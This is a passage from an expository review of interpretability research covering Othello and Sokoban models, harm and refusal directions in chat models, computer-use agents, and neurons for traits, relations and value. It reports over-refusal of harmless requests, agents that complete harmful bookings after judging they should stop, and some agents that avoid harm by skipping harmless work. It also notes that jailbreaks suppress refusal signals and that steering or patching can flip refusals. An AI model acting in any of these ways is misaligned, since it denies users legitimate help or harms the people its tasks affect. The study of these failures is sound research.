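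The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a network could use thousands of local rules to compute one board and thousands more to read it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) separate computing a state from using it in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They divide a network into two stages, where z = f₁(x) is the activity in the middle and y = f₂(z) is the output. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of the world from z. The world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read that state from the input x, and the network uses it if the output can be computed from that state.

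None of this restricts how f₁ computes the board, but the definition does exclude part of Othello-GPT's board. A square away from the centre is empty if nobody has played there, and a linear function can read that directly from the list of moves, so only the ownership of the discs clearly counts as learned.

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post gave two further reasons not to take local rules as evidence against a board model. First, an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks in parallel. Second, a transformer cannot compute the board by updating the previous board one move at a time, as a person would. By the layer where it finishes the previous board, it is too far along in computing the current one to start from that result. Rules that are usually right and are corrected later may be close to the best method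 available in eight layers.

In studies from 2025, local rules explain the step from board to moves better than they explain how the network computes the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes a circuit that copies each disc's colour from earlier moves. The circuit is in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the list of moves. Maar also proposed a theory of how neurons compute which discs change colour, and then disproved it. He takes his results as mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. Singh and colleagues agree that this part of the computation does not follow rules of the kind their trees can find.

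Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. After layer 5, they removed the directions that their linear probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as chance, and they conclude that the representation is unique. The 33% is a little odd because always answering "empty" would be right for nearly half of all squares, though it would make sense as an average over the three possible answers. The test also detects only copies that a linear probe can read. Measuring the network's moves after the removal would be more informative, because any that were still legal would show how much of the decision does not depend on this copy of the board.

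Studies of other networks support the board model but provide little information about neurons. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board with a linear probe even from a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and compared their internal representations using methods designed for matching words across languages. The paper presents the results as more direct evidence for a board model than probes provide. If all the networks learned the same board, their representations should be similar, but learning the same local rules could also make them similar.

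Othello-GPT thus has something like the separate store of concepts that Ruthenis predicts, although the boundary is gradual. The board becomes more readable from layer to layer, and pattern neurons begin to appear in layer 3, before the board is complete. The neurons at the boundary necessarily belong to both sides, because a network can act on a concept only if some neurons both respond to it and change the output.

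### Planned moves in Sokoban

Othello-GPT never has to commit to a course of action. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the level impossible to solve, and good play requires looking ahead.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced an agent for such tasks called DRC. It learns by reinforcement learning and has no built-in search program or model of the game. It runs a stack of recurrent layers, usually three, several times before each action. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the level, with a group of neurons for every square. The agent solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning.

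Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025. They trained linear probes for two concepts at each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

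The labels came from the agent's later actions. The probes predicted these labels much better than similar probes that saw only the level, so the network had computed something about the agent's future actions that was not easy to read from the level alone.

Bush and colleagues then kept the agent still at the start of a level while its network continued to run. The probes became more accurate with each internal step, as expected if the agent were building a plan. In individual levels, the researchers saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the two met. The agent also dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that works from both ends and follows several routes at once.

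To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its directions for the relevant movements at squares on the long route. The agent then took the longer route in most levels, much more often than when they added random directions. Since the layout had not changed, the result shows that the plan itself influences later actions.

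Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described a network of the same type in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). A *channel* in such a network is a set of neurons, one per square, that all use the same weights. They found channels that each stand for a direction of movement. High activity at a square in the "right" channel, for example, means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

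The connections between these neurons build the plan. Suppose that a box is in column 2 of a row and the target is in column 5:

1. The "right" neuron for column 2 becomes active, starting a route at the box.
2. Its connections activate the "right" neuron for column 3, because that is where the box would be after the push.
3. Another route starts at the target and extends backwards, activating the "right" neuron for column 4 and then the one for column 3.
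4. The two routes meet. If there is a wall in the way, negative activity spreads back from it and cancels the last steps, so that another route can take over.

The weights that link one square to the next therefore contain knowledge of where a box ends up after a push, and the neurons they connect hold the plan. A count of concept neurons in this network would not include the knowledge of what a push does, because that knowledge is in the connections between decisions.

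"The agent will push this box right" also fits both definitions, because it meets Freiesleben's two conditions for a concept and helps select the agent's moves, which makes it a decision. A two-by-two test of the planned push against the decision to push would have no cases of one without the other, since they are the same variable at different times.

A useful test would instead separate the layout of the level, the plan and the next action. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the plan while the layout stayed the same. The plan can also stay the same while the next action changes, as when the agent has to walk up, then left, to reach a box it will push right. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a Sokoban agent sometimes walks in circles before difficult levels, which gives its network more time to compute. While the agent circles, a neuron for a planned push could stay active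 as activity changes in the neurons that select each step.

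## Harmfulness and refusal in language models

When a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, it has usually both detected the harm and decided not to answer. One can occur without the other when the chatbot mistakenly refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to fill the off-diagonal cells of the two-by-two design. They studied three open chat models, Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

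The harmless requests that the models refused come from XSTest, a set of questions that contain alarming words. Llama3, for example, refused to tell a user the easiest way to "sever" their employment with a company. The harmful requests that the models answered come largely from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, because the models refused almost everything in the two other sets the researchers tried.

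### Two places to look in the prompt

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate residual stream for each one. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the model's reply begins. Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at two tokens:

- the last token of the user's instruction, which they call t_inst;
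- the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed ones, which they call t_post-inst.

Both tokens come after the full request, so the activity at either one can contain information about all of it.

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activity over harmful requests that the model refused, and separately over harmless requests that it answered. These averages are the centres of two clusters. They then scored the activity h for each mistaken response by comparing it with both centres:

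s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. For example, if the centres were (3, 1) and (1, 3), a request with activity (2, 1) would have similarities of 0.99 and 0.71. Its score would be 0.28, so it would belong with the refused harmful requests.

The two centres differ in both harm and refusal, so a score alone doesn't tell us which of them the activity tracks. The mistakes do, because the two possibilities predict opposite signs:

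| Request | Score if the clusters follow harm | Score if they follow refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |
| Harmful, answered | Positive | Negative |

At the end of the instruction, the average scores in all three models had the signs expected for harm. At the end of the prompt, they had the signs expected for refusal. That pattern appeared in early layers of Llama3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama2. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where the scores for both kinds of mistake matched harm in all three models.

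An average can hide many exceptions, however. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that averages the score at the end of the instruction over all layers and calls a request harmful if the result is positive. Its accuracy on the mistakes shows how often the pattern holds for single requests:

| Model | Refused harmless requests called harmless | Answered harmful requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|
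| Llama2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

This is good evidence that the models often represent a request as harmless even when they refuse it. The evidence that they represent a request as harmful when they answer it is strong only in Llama2. Llama3 and Qwen2 put more than 40% of the harmful requests they answered on the harmless side, so they may have failed to recognise the harm in many of those cases. These requests are also hard for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests, which caught between 37% and 59% of them.

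Some of the detector's errors probably come from the positions of the cluster centres. The detector based on Qwen2 correctly classified 21.5% of a separate set of texts with sexual content, but adding about 50 such texts to the harmful cluster raised this to 94.1%. The model's activity evidently differed between these texts and harmless ones, but the original centres were poorly placed to separate them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right threshold either.

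The wording of the requests may also affect the scores. Alarming words should move a harmless request towards the harmful cluster, which makes the negative scores at the end of the instruction more convincing. At the end of the prompt, though, the positive scores of refused harmless requests could be due to these words rather than the refusal. Comparing refused and answered questions within XSTest would help to rule this out, since both kinds contain alarming words.

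### A question that reverses the reply

To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers calculated a direction from each pair of clusters. The *harmfulness direction* is the centre of the harmful cluster minus the centre of the harmless one, both taken at the end of the instruction. The *refusal direction* is the centre of the refused cluster minus the centre of the answered one, both taken at the end of the prompt.

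Adding either direction to the models' activity made them refuse harmless requests. Llama3 refused 94% of these requests when the harmfulness direction was added at layer 9, and 100% when the refusal direction was added at layer 11. The harmfulness direction may make the model represent the requests as harmful, which then leads to a refusal, or both directions may trigger refusals directly.

Zhao and colleagues designed the *reply inversion* test to tell these apart. They took a request such as how to kill the lights in a room and appended a question: could this prompt cause harm? The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Seeing harm should now lead to an agreeable word, while an urge to refuse should lead to a negative one:

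| Direction added to a harmless request | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | An answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of Qwen2's replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Results were similar with other wordings of the question and with Llama3. In both models, directions taken from the last token of the instruction changed the replies more than directions from neighbouring tokens did.

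A further experiment ran the test in reverse on Qwen2, using harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, for which the correct reply is "Certainly". The researchers subtracted harmfulness directions computed from different categories of harm and recorded how often the model replied "No" at the best layer:

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Replies of "No" |
|---|---|
| The same category | 100% |
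| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The harmfulness direction is an average over several related concepts, some of which have little influence on how the model judges the others. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. For refusal directions, the same comparison gave an average of 0.89, as one would expect if many concepts lead to one decision.

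The researchers did not test the two directions in the same way. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, because it had almost no effect otherwise. The refusal direction could therefore have directly favoured the word "No", however the model judged the request. The model was also already going to say "No", so the unchanged reply is weak evidence that its judgement stayed the same. The effect of the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because it produced a reply that a general tendency to refuse would have made less likely.

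The researchers also varied the wording of the question between models, choosing one that worked for each, because small models sometimes answered the original request instead. This is reasonable, but it gave the researchers some freedom to find the result they expected.

A follow-up, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), repeated the test on newer models. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But when the test compared the harm direction with a random one at matched strength, the harm direction reversed no Llama replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama, though two thirds of replies stayed the same even in Qwen2.5.

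### Separate directions, connected variables

None of this shows that harm and refusal use different neurons. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure single neurons. They describe their work as an "existence proof" that a model can represent harm separably from refusal, but the same neurons could carry both variables along separate directions, as n1 and n2 did. The next step would be to measure each neuron's concept effect and decision effect at a single position.

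The low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions doesn't establish that they represent separate variables. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. (Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size.) But both directions came mainly from the same comparison, between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, taken at different tokens. A network may represent the same variable along different directions at different tokens.

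Later studies provide more evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction with the change in activity that accompanies a refusal, layer by layer, in a multilingual model. Their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, where their means differed by 0.95 standard deviations. The refusal-related change grew from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. These sizes may exaggerate the trend, since activity in general may also grow through a network's layers. Still, the order fits the gradual view described earlier, in which layers near the input represent the situation and later layers represent the response.

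*HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions were separated in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most clearly in late ones, and reported the same structure in five model families. In GPT-OSS, an open model that reasons before it answers, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between its readings of harm and refusal. The harm reading separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations.

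Harm and refusal remain connected, as expected in a model that refuses requests because they are harmful. Among requests that the models handled correctly, the two scores rose and fell together, and adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals. The strength of the connection varies by model. In Qwen2 and Llama2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to cause a refusal. In the model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction at layer 10 affected refusal words, but the effect faded before the output.

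The concept that leads to a refusal may not be harm in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models and concludes that refusal depends on harm in two of them, with causal evidence for only one. In the third, refusal depends on moral content more broadly, and in the fourth it could depend on either. Looking only for neurons that respond to harm might therefore miss part of what the decision depends on.

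The connection between harmfulness and refusal can also fail. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak attempts lower the refusal score but leave the harm score high.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested how much of the decision whether to refuse is still unsettled after a model has recognised harm. Their method teaches a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct which layers to run for each token, so that it can skip the others to save computation. To design it, they needed to know which layers matter for recognising harm and which for refusing.

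A separate linear probe for danger was trained at each layer on the activity at the last token of the prompt. The probe at layer 16 of 32 reached an AUC of 0.946. Because models refuse most harmful prompts, such a probe could partly be detecting an upcoming refusal. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 detected danger and the model still gave a harmful answer. For at least those prompts, the probe was detecting something other than an upcoming refusal.

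The researchers then kept the prompt the same and changed whether a single later layer ran. This reversed the outcome in seven combinations of prompt and layer, either from a refusal to a harmful answer or the reverse. Another 170 combinations that began as refusals stayed refusals. Later computation can therefore still determine the answer after harm has become readable, but a single layer rarely does so by itself. The model may spread the decision over several layers, so that the other layers compensate when one is changed.

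Li and Harris also took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced the activity at one token of layer 16 with the activity from a harmful version of the request. The model first said it was not capable of providing tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws anyway. A random replacement of the same size did not produce that opening. This is only one example, and the copied activity would have contained whatever the model represented about both harm and refusal, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

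It does show that a model can produce the words of a refusal without refusing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found the same distinction in ten vision-language models. Changing neurons linked to refusal altered the decision in most of the models, but in two it mainly altered the stock phrases. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their steering figures of 94% and 100% could include replies that went on to help.

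### Agents that answer "stop" and carry on

Researchers can also compare a model's judgement with its actions without examining its internals. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. Each task is ordinary office work. The instruction and every page are harmless on their own, but two facts on different pages together make the final step dangerous. For example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case with water at 32 °C.

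Across ten configurations of general-purpose models, the agents opened the page with the fact about the person in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led to it. The researchers then showed the same models the pages from each task, asked whether to proceed or stop, and compared each reply with what the agent had done when it carried out the task.

| | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
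| Harmful tasks answered "stop" | 90–97% | 62–73% |
| Harmless twins answered "stop" | 9–15% | 38–44% |

"Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. With thinking, the models distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones well, yet they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful ones. Between 81% and 89% of the harms they carried out were in tasks they had answered "stop" to. From these ranges we can work out how often a model went ahead against its own judgement:

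lowest possible share: 18% × 81% / 97% = 15%

highest possible share: 51% × 89% / 90% = 50%

Depending on the model, agents carried out the harm in 15% to 50% of the tasks they had judged they should stop. They avoided it in the rest, though some of those runs may have ended for other reasons. When the agents did not think first, their judgement itself was poor, so harmful actions in those runs often reflect a failure to recognise the danger.

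A model might notice a conflict when it sees the pages side by side but miss it when working through a task one screen at a time. The agents' written reasoning suggests that this explains only part of the gap. One version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated the conflict before confirming in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 50%. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this "a potential safety issue", but still booked the scan. Zhou and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what drives the action.

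Forgetting seems to account for some of the rest. The researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the click that would confirm the booking and asked it whether to go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. The agents kept their two previous screenshots and a history of their replies and actions, but not their earlier reasoning. A conflict that an agent had noticed several steps earlier could therefore be missing from its input when it decided.

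Agents also carried out the harm less often when the warning was in the user's instruction than when the same sentence was in an email on the screen. Across four DeepSeek configurations, they did so in 0.9% to 17.0% of runs with the warning in the instruction and 7.4% to 58.3% with it in the email. Quoting the colleague's warning in the user's instruction worked nearly as well as having the user give it, so where the warning appeared mattered much more than who gave it.

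Five configurations of Claude and GPT models each caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of them did so partly by doing less, completing only 24% to 66% of the harmless twins. But GPT-6.1-sol, at its lowest reasoning effort, completed 83.6% of the twins and caused harm in 3.6% of runs, so a large gap between judgement and action is not inevitable.

The gap also appears with limits unrelated to harm. A control experiment replaced safety limits with budgets, such as a cap on the price of a tour. When the limit appeared only on the screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with it, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the matching safety limits. These agents often fail to act on facts on the screen, though they act on facts about safety somewhat more often than on most others.

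## Neurons selected for traits, relations and value in language models

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal but did not measure single neurons. Other researchers have identified individual neurons that track a variable and then changed them. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) did this for personality traits. Changing the neurons gave them much more control over what a probe read from the model than over what the model answered.

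### Personality traits

Harada and Hamada used the 60 statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire that measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness with 12 statements each. The model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read one statement and had to name the trait it described. Linear probes could identify the trait from about a fifth of the way through the network to the last layer.

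To select neurons for a trait, the researchers ranked the statements by each neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt and scored each ranking by *average precision*. For each statement about the trait, they calculated the fraction of statements ranked at or above it that were about the trait, then averaged these fractions. For example, if the two statements about extraversion come first and third in a neuron's ranking of five, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the neuron's score for extraversion is their average, 0.83.

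They then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another. They set the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activity on statements about that trait, and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their activity on statements about other traits. They changed the top 30% of neurons, which for Llama 3 is about 4,300 in a single layer or 138,000 in the whole network.

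| Neurons changed | Outcome measured | Moved to the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | Probe reading at layer 16 | Over 80% of trials for some traits, with little spillover |
| Layer 16 | Trait name the model generates | Close to 0% |
| All layers | Trait name the model generates | Up to about 50%, often with more spillover |

"Spillover" means the result moved to a third trait. In the probe's readings, raising only the target's neurons caused almost no spillover. Lowering only the original trait's neurons caused a lot, and the reading reached the target only about once for every four times it went elsewhere. Random movement among the four other traits would reach the target once for every three misses, so lowering these neurons removed the original trait without steering the reading toward the target.

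Extraversion was the easiest trait name to induce. When the researchers tried to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. The effects were smallest for conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

The two results for layer 16 make the fairest comparison, because the same layer was changed in both. The probe reads the residual stream right where the altered neurons add to it, so nothing can undo the change first. But the model's answer also depends on the half of the network after layer 16, and Harada and Hamada suggest that other components counteract or dilute the change before it reaches the answer.

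The experiment is a limited test of decisions. The model only output the name of a trait, so the results don't show whether it would write in a more sociable or more anxious way. The correct name always matches the statement's trait, so the selected neurons could be tracking either. The researchers used the same 60 statements to select the neurons and to test them, and they report no comparison with the same number of random neurons. That comparison would show how much of the effect comes from pushing thousands of neurons to extreme values at once.

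They also measured the overlap between the top 10% of neurons for each trait. Every pair of traits shared far fewer neurons than random sets would, but the selection method makes this likely. A neuron that ranks all 12 extraversion statements first can score at most 0.33 for any other trait, while a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method does not look for neurons that serve several traits, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model uses separate neurons for different traits.

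### What activates a neuron and what it promotes

Average precision depends only on what activates a neuron, not on what the neuron adds to the residual stream. This could explain much of the gap between the probe and the answer. Suppose a neuron's output weights are (2, 0.1), the probe's reading equals the first number in the stream, and the score of a trait's name equals the second. Raising the neuron's activity by 5 raises the probe's reading by 10 but the name's score by only 0.5. The neuron could therefore have perfect average precision for its trait and still have very little effect on the answer.

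In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) studied single neurons and the features that sparse autoencoders find. They showed that descriptions based on the inputs that activate a neuron or feature often miss its effect on the output. One feature, for example, is active on text about business competition but promotes words about war. We need to look at both its inputs and its effect on the output to see that it stands for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

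They had a language model describe each feature from one of three sources: the texts that activate it most, the words its output weights promote most, or the words whose scores change most when the feature is amplified. They tested each description in two ways:

- **Input test:** another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced higher average activity.
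- **Output test:** a judge saw three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying random features, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on promoted words did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the two output-based methods. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests.

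The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, covered different aspects that made sense together for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so the share with similar descriptions may be different among features in general.

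Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most. The scores are:

input score = share of the tokens that activate the feature most that are on its list

output score = P(feature amplified) − P(normal)

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability in P are those of the listed token that the model ranks highest after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". A feature with a high output score makes the model likely to produce the words on its own list. Two features of Gemma-2 illustrate the extremes:

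| Listed tokens | Layer | Input score | Output score | Effect of amplifying the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of "primary" | 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | None at first, then "school" over and over |
| Forms of "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.808 | A coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair |

The model repeats "school", as one would expect if it behaved as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature represents the input, and the model's output depends on that representation.

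Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in total. Few features scored high on both, and most scored near zero on at least one. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. This fits the gradual view described earlier.

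A feature can both respond to a concept and affect a decision, even if its input score is low. The input score is high only if a feature promotes the same words that activate it. The Othello neuron that promotes a move to C0 would score zero, because it is activated by a pattern of discs rather than by the move itself. A feature that was active on descriptions of crimes and promoted "Sorry" would also score zero. The input score therefore misses the features most likely to link a concept to a decision.

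Selecting features by output score made steering work better. Keeping only features with a score above 0.9 raised the average number of listed words in the generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This gain is partly circular because the score and the test count words from the same list. On AxBench, a separate benchmark, the filter raised results from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The researchers' reported "2–3x" improvement is relative to the lower figures that AxBench's creators had published for such features. The filtered results are 1.9 and 1.2 times the researchers' own unfiltered results.

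*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour was not the best way to change that behaviour.

The trait neurons that Harada and Hamada identified also fit this pattern. The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19 of 32, mostly at depths where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. This match is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and one scored neurons while the other scored features. A direct test would calculate how strongly each trait neuron promotes the trait's name, then change the strongest and weakest promoters separately. If the neurons' effects on output explain the gap, changing a few strong promoters should shift the model's answer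 more than changing thousands of neurons chosen by average precision.

### Relations and the things they connect

Most facts connect two things by a relation, as "company CEO" connects Nvidia and Jensen Huang. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that track a relation regardless of which things it connects. They gave two Llama-2 models prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" for 12 relations. For each relation, they ranked neurons by average precision, using each neuron's mean activity over the prompt, and took the top 3,000, which is less than 0.4% of those considered in either model.

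For most relations, setting the relation's neurons to zero lowered accuracy, even for people and companies not used to select them. Setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. When the researchers translated the questions into five other languages, setting the selected neurons to zero still lowered accuracy on nearly all the relations, so the neurons were not just detecting English phrases.

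The researchers then used the same method to find neurons for 11 concepts, such as "company" and "landmark". To keep relations out, they gave all the concepts the same neutral beginnings, such as "Lincoln has a". In the 13-billion-parameter model, most of the neurons were selected only for a relation or only for a concept. The larger overlaps were mainly between a relation and the kind of thing it connects, such as "company CEO" and "company", or "company headquarters" and "city".

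Two random sets of 3,000 neurons in this model would share about seven, so even sets that are mostly separate can overlap far more than expected by chance.

A relation is only a partial substitute for a decision. "CEO of" rules out cities and dates, but the correct name also depends on the company. The relation is also stated in the prompt, so it meets the definition of a concept as a property of the input. The result therefore shows that two kinds of information that jointly determine an answer can have mostly different neurons. Identifying neurons for the answer itself would require prompts in which different subjects and relations lead to the same name, for example someone who is both the head of a company and the father of another person in the data.

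The study also shows that overlap poorly predicts side effects. "Company CEO" and "company headquarters" share many neurons, yet switching off the CEO neurons slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. Switching off the neurons for a person's professional sport greatly reduced accuracy on their playing position, but switching off the position neurons did not have the same effect on answers about the sport. In the smaller model, switching off the neurons for any of five other relations improved answers about people's mothers.

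Switching off a whole set of neurons can also have an effect that switching off its parts separately does not. In the smaller model, Liu and colleagues found 103 answers that stayed correct when they switched off 1,000 neurons but became wrong when they switched off 3,000. When they switched off only the extra 2,000, 25 of the 103 were wrong. The other 78 were wrong only when both groups were off, so an experimenter who tested each group separately would have concluded that neither mattered for these answers.

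### Value and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small number of "value neurons" represent a language model's chance of reaching the right answer to the problem it is solving. This chance changes as the model writes, and is the kind of quantity that a critic predicts in reinforcement learning. The value neurons are individual numbers in the residual stream, whereas the neurons in the studies of traits and relations are in the layers that add to the stream.

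The researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's residual stream whether its final answer would be correct. Then they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, a few at a time. The predictions stayed about as good when less than 1% of the inputs remained, and the researchers called those remaining inputs value neurons. In a model with 3,584 numbers in its residual stream, 1% is about 36.

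The predictions are only modestly accurate before the model starts to write. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole stream and 0.62 for question length. In the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The value neurons may therefore partly track general signs of difficulty. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

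Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero drastically affected Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. The model normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons for predicting the next token zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
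| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

The last column comes from a probe with the same design that predicted the next token instead of success. Its top neurons had a 0.7% overlap with the value neurons, close to the 0.5% expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues also compared how zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 affected different kinds of task. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions of ARC. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward.

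Length could also explain the difference. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and small disturbances to each one can add up, whereas a factual answer may need only a few tokens. Testing factual questions that require long answers would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only layer 2. At layer 5, where accuracy fell to almost nothing, factual recall might have fallen sharply too.

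Removing the value neurons stops the model from doing algebra. This should not happen if they only estimated the chance of success, because removing the critic from a trained actor-critic agent leaves its choice of actions unchanged. Either the model uses the estimate as it works, or the same neurons also carry information that the solution needs, which would make them shared neurons. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, an experimenter would have to change the estimate along its own direction and leave the rest of those neurons' activity alone.

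Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select other neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with outliers, the numbers in the stream with unusually large activity. They tested several known kinds of outlier in layer 2. The largest resulting drop in the MATH500 score was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so outliers are unlikely to explain the whole effect. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication but do not give its results.

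The sets were fairly stable across related models. With 1% of neurons selected, the Jaccard indices between a base model's set and those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning were 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 by chance. For sets of equal size, an index of 0.28 means that about 44% of the neurons in each set are also in the other.

The second group, "dopamine neurons", tracks changes in the chance of success. The researchers estimated that chance at the end of each paragraph by letting the model finish the solution several times. They trained a second probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next, ignoring changes of 0.3 or less. In two examples, one neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error. These neurons are named after dopamine cells in animals, which signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected.

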